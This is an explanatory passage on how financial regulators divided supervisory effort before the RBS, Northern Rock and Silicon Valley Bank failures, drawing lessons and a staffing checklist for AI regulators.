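The shift made large banks slightly safer and small banks considerably riskier, so the average bank became riskier. Supervisors could still have been right to make it, because the failure of a large bank can bring down its lenders and cut off credit to the whole economy. The study's averages imply that small banks held only about 6% of all assets, and that the shift reduced total harm if a dollar of assets at a distressed large bank does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as a dollar at a distressed small one.

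The implied weights meet this condition, since a dollar at the average large bank gets about twice the weight of a dollar at the average small one. But the weights are inferred from the supervisors' own choices, so they can't be used to show that those choices were right. That requires a separate estimate of the damage from large failures. An AI regulator that moves staff from many small firms to a few developers of the most capable models needs the same kind of estimate, but has less evidence about how far a failure would spread.

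### The Financial Services Authority and RBS

Before the crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was responsible for both the soundness of banks and how firms treated their customers. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the government eventually put £45.5 billion into it. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA's report, describes how the regulator had come to give the soundness of banks a lower priority than "treating customers fairly". The FSA's managers believed that financial markets were stable and that international capital rules would keep banks safe. They also deliberately gave a low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to pay people who want their money back.

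Six people supervised RBS in August 2007, just before the crisis began, and 23 did by 2011. In 2005 the FSA's chairman had assured the prime minister that it used only a fraction of the staff that American regulators used for banks of similar size. Supervisors judged RBS's managers largely by how well they engaged with the regulator's priorities, which included fair treatment of customers. In April 2007 an internal panel decided that risk management was not a high priority for that year's assessment of the bank.

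The RBS team mostly did what its managers expected, so the case is evidence about how the FSA divided its effort. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that the government nationalised in early 2008, is different because the FSA failed to follow its own approach. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, the team responsible for Northern Rock did not mainly work on banks, and the FSA had stretched the time between major reviews from two years to three. The FSA's chief executive said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have saved the lender (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

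The British government later made a separate body, the Prudential Regulation Authority, responsible for the soundness of banks. The FSA expected this to keep attention on soundness even when most people thought the danger was low. A separate body works much like a floor on attention, but it also makes it harder to move staff to other work that needs them more.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

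Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from almost $70 billion in 2019 to over $100 billion in 2020, while the hours supervisors spent on it fell from 7,919 to 6,872, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Hours per billion dollars of assets thus fell from over 110 to under 70. Early in the pandemic, officials classed the bank as low risk because its customers were not in hotels, restaurants or tourism, and supervisors cancelled five examinations.

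The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to recommend how many hours supervisors should spend on each risk at a bank. It had developed the model for banks with assets under $10 billion. For 2019 it recommended 3,920 hours on the risk of bad loans at Silicon Valley Bank and 50 on liquidity. Supervisors could and did exceed the recommendations, but one called the model "a detrimental handcuff".

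Closer supervision started only when a bank passed $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve found that this created a "cliff effect", because staff planned the new team's work only after the bank had crossed that threshold. By 2022 supervision hours had risen to 24,719, but the supervisors concentrated on governance and risk-management procedures. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, including at least a dozen on computer systems and data security, six on liquidity, and one on interest-rate risk. The interest-rate finding dated from November 2022, although the bank had broken its own limits on that risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

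People disagree about whether the staff shortage was the main problem. Across the Federal Reserve, supervisory staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew by 37%. The review suggested that effort may have gone to newer concerns such as cybersecurity. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners needed to focus their attention and existing powers on core financial risks, and that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough. The hours in 2022 support this argument, since examiners did more than three times as much work as in 2020 but did not make the largest danger a priority in time. They are weaker evidence about 2019 and 2020, when a larger team might have had time to look for it.

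### How far the two cases support more work on tail risks

Official reports on bank failures overstate what can be learned from them, because nobody writes a report about a thinly supervised bank that survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator supervises 100 banks thinly and 100 closely, and that six of the first group and three of the second fail. Inquiries into the six would find thin supervision every time, although the 94 banks that survived were also thinly supervised. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), published in Liberty Street Economics by the economists who did the hours study, says that an outside observer can infer almost nothing from a single failure, since even a careful bank with good supervisors can be unlucky.

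The British case is the better evidence for protecting work on tail risks, because the FSA had an explicit ranking and its managers acted on it. But the FSA also concluded that the capital rules contributed more to the failure than its supervision did. Nobody measured how much harm its work for customers had prevented, so the case does not show that the FSA should have moved staff away from that work. In its reforms, the FSA added staff, improved their skills, supervised banks more closely and focused far more on their capital and liquidity.

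In the American case, supervisors could have measured the risk with the ordinary methods of the time, so it is stronger evidence for checking fast-growing firms more often than for working on dangers that nobody can quantify. It also shows a drawback of the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators supervised the largest banks most closely, and Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly just below the size threshold for that supervision.

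Together, the cases justify keeping some tail-risk work going through quiet years, when managers are most tempted to cut it, but they cannot show how much to keep. Bank supervisors also had many failures before 2008 to learn from, so they knew which weaknesses to look for, whereas AI regulators mostly do not.

### A checklist for an AI regulator

| What to check | Records to keep | Warning sign |
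|---|---|---|
| Implied weights | Staff-years on each harm; probabilities in the register | Managers cannot defend the weights |
| Shadow prices between units | Workload and results per staff-year | One more person would prevent far more harm in one unit than in another |
| Effort following headlines | Monthly hours, news stories and measured harm | Hours follow the news but not the harm |
| Quiet areas | Date of the last random check for each harm | No check for two years |

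When calculating implied weights, the regulator should count only staff whom managers could have moved. In the opening example, if court cases and compulsory complaints tied up all 80 people working on fraud, the division would not reflect the managers' priorities. If those duties took 50 people, managers chose to keep the other 30 there, and the implied probability of 0.03% still holds.

The regulator can copy the Federal Reserve study and compare each unit's workload with its hours. Suppose one Irish authority has ten specialists for 20 high-risk systems and another has two for 40. If the systems are similarly harmful, the next specialist should go to the second authority. The gains may be modest. In the bank study, equalising shadow prices between districts would have reduced severe stress by about 7% when weighted by assets, and by almost nothing when every bank counted equally. Lending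 staff between units is therefore worth trying before a reorganisation.

Headlines sometimes contain real information, so a regulator should not ignore them. When managers move people because of a news story, they can record why, and six months later compare the faults found per hour on the new task with the rate on the work it displaced. If the new task had the lower rate after several moves in a row, the regulator is probably reacting too much to news. Managers should also record when they cut work on an area because it has been calm, since such cuts are how the FSA's attention drifted from the soundness of banks.

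An area without complaints may be safe, or no one may be looking for problems there. If inspections of 30 randomly chosen firms all come back clean, a regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of firms in the area have the fault. At 150 hours each, those 30 inspections take three staff-years. Ten clean inspections take one staff-year, but a quarter of the firms could still have the fault.

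Between random checks, the regulator can track how many hours it spends per million users of each AI product. If a chatbot's users double in a year and the hours spent on it stay the same, that figure halves, and the regulator should examine the chatbot even if nobody has complained.
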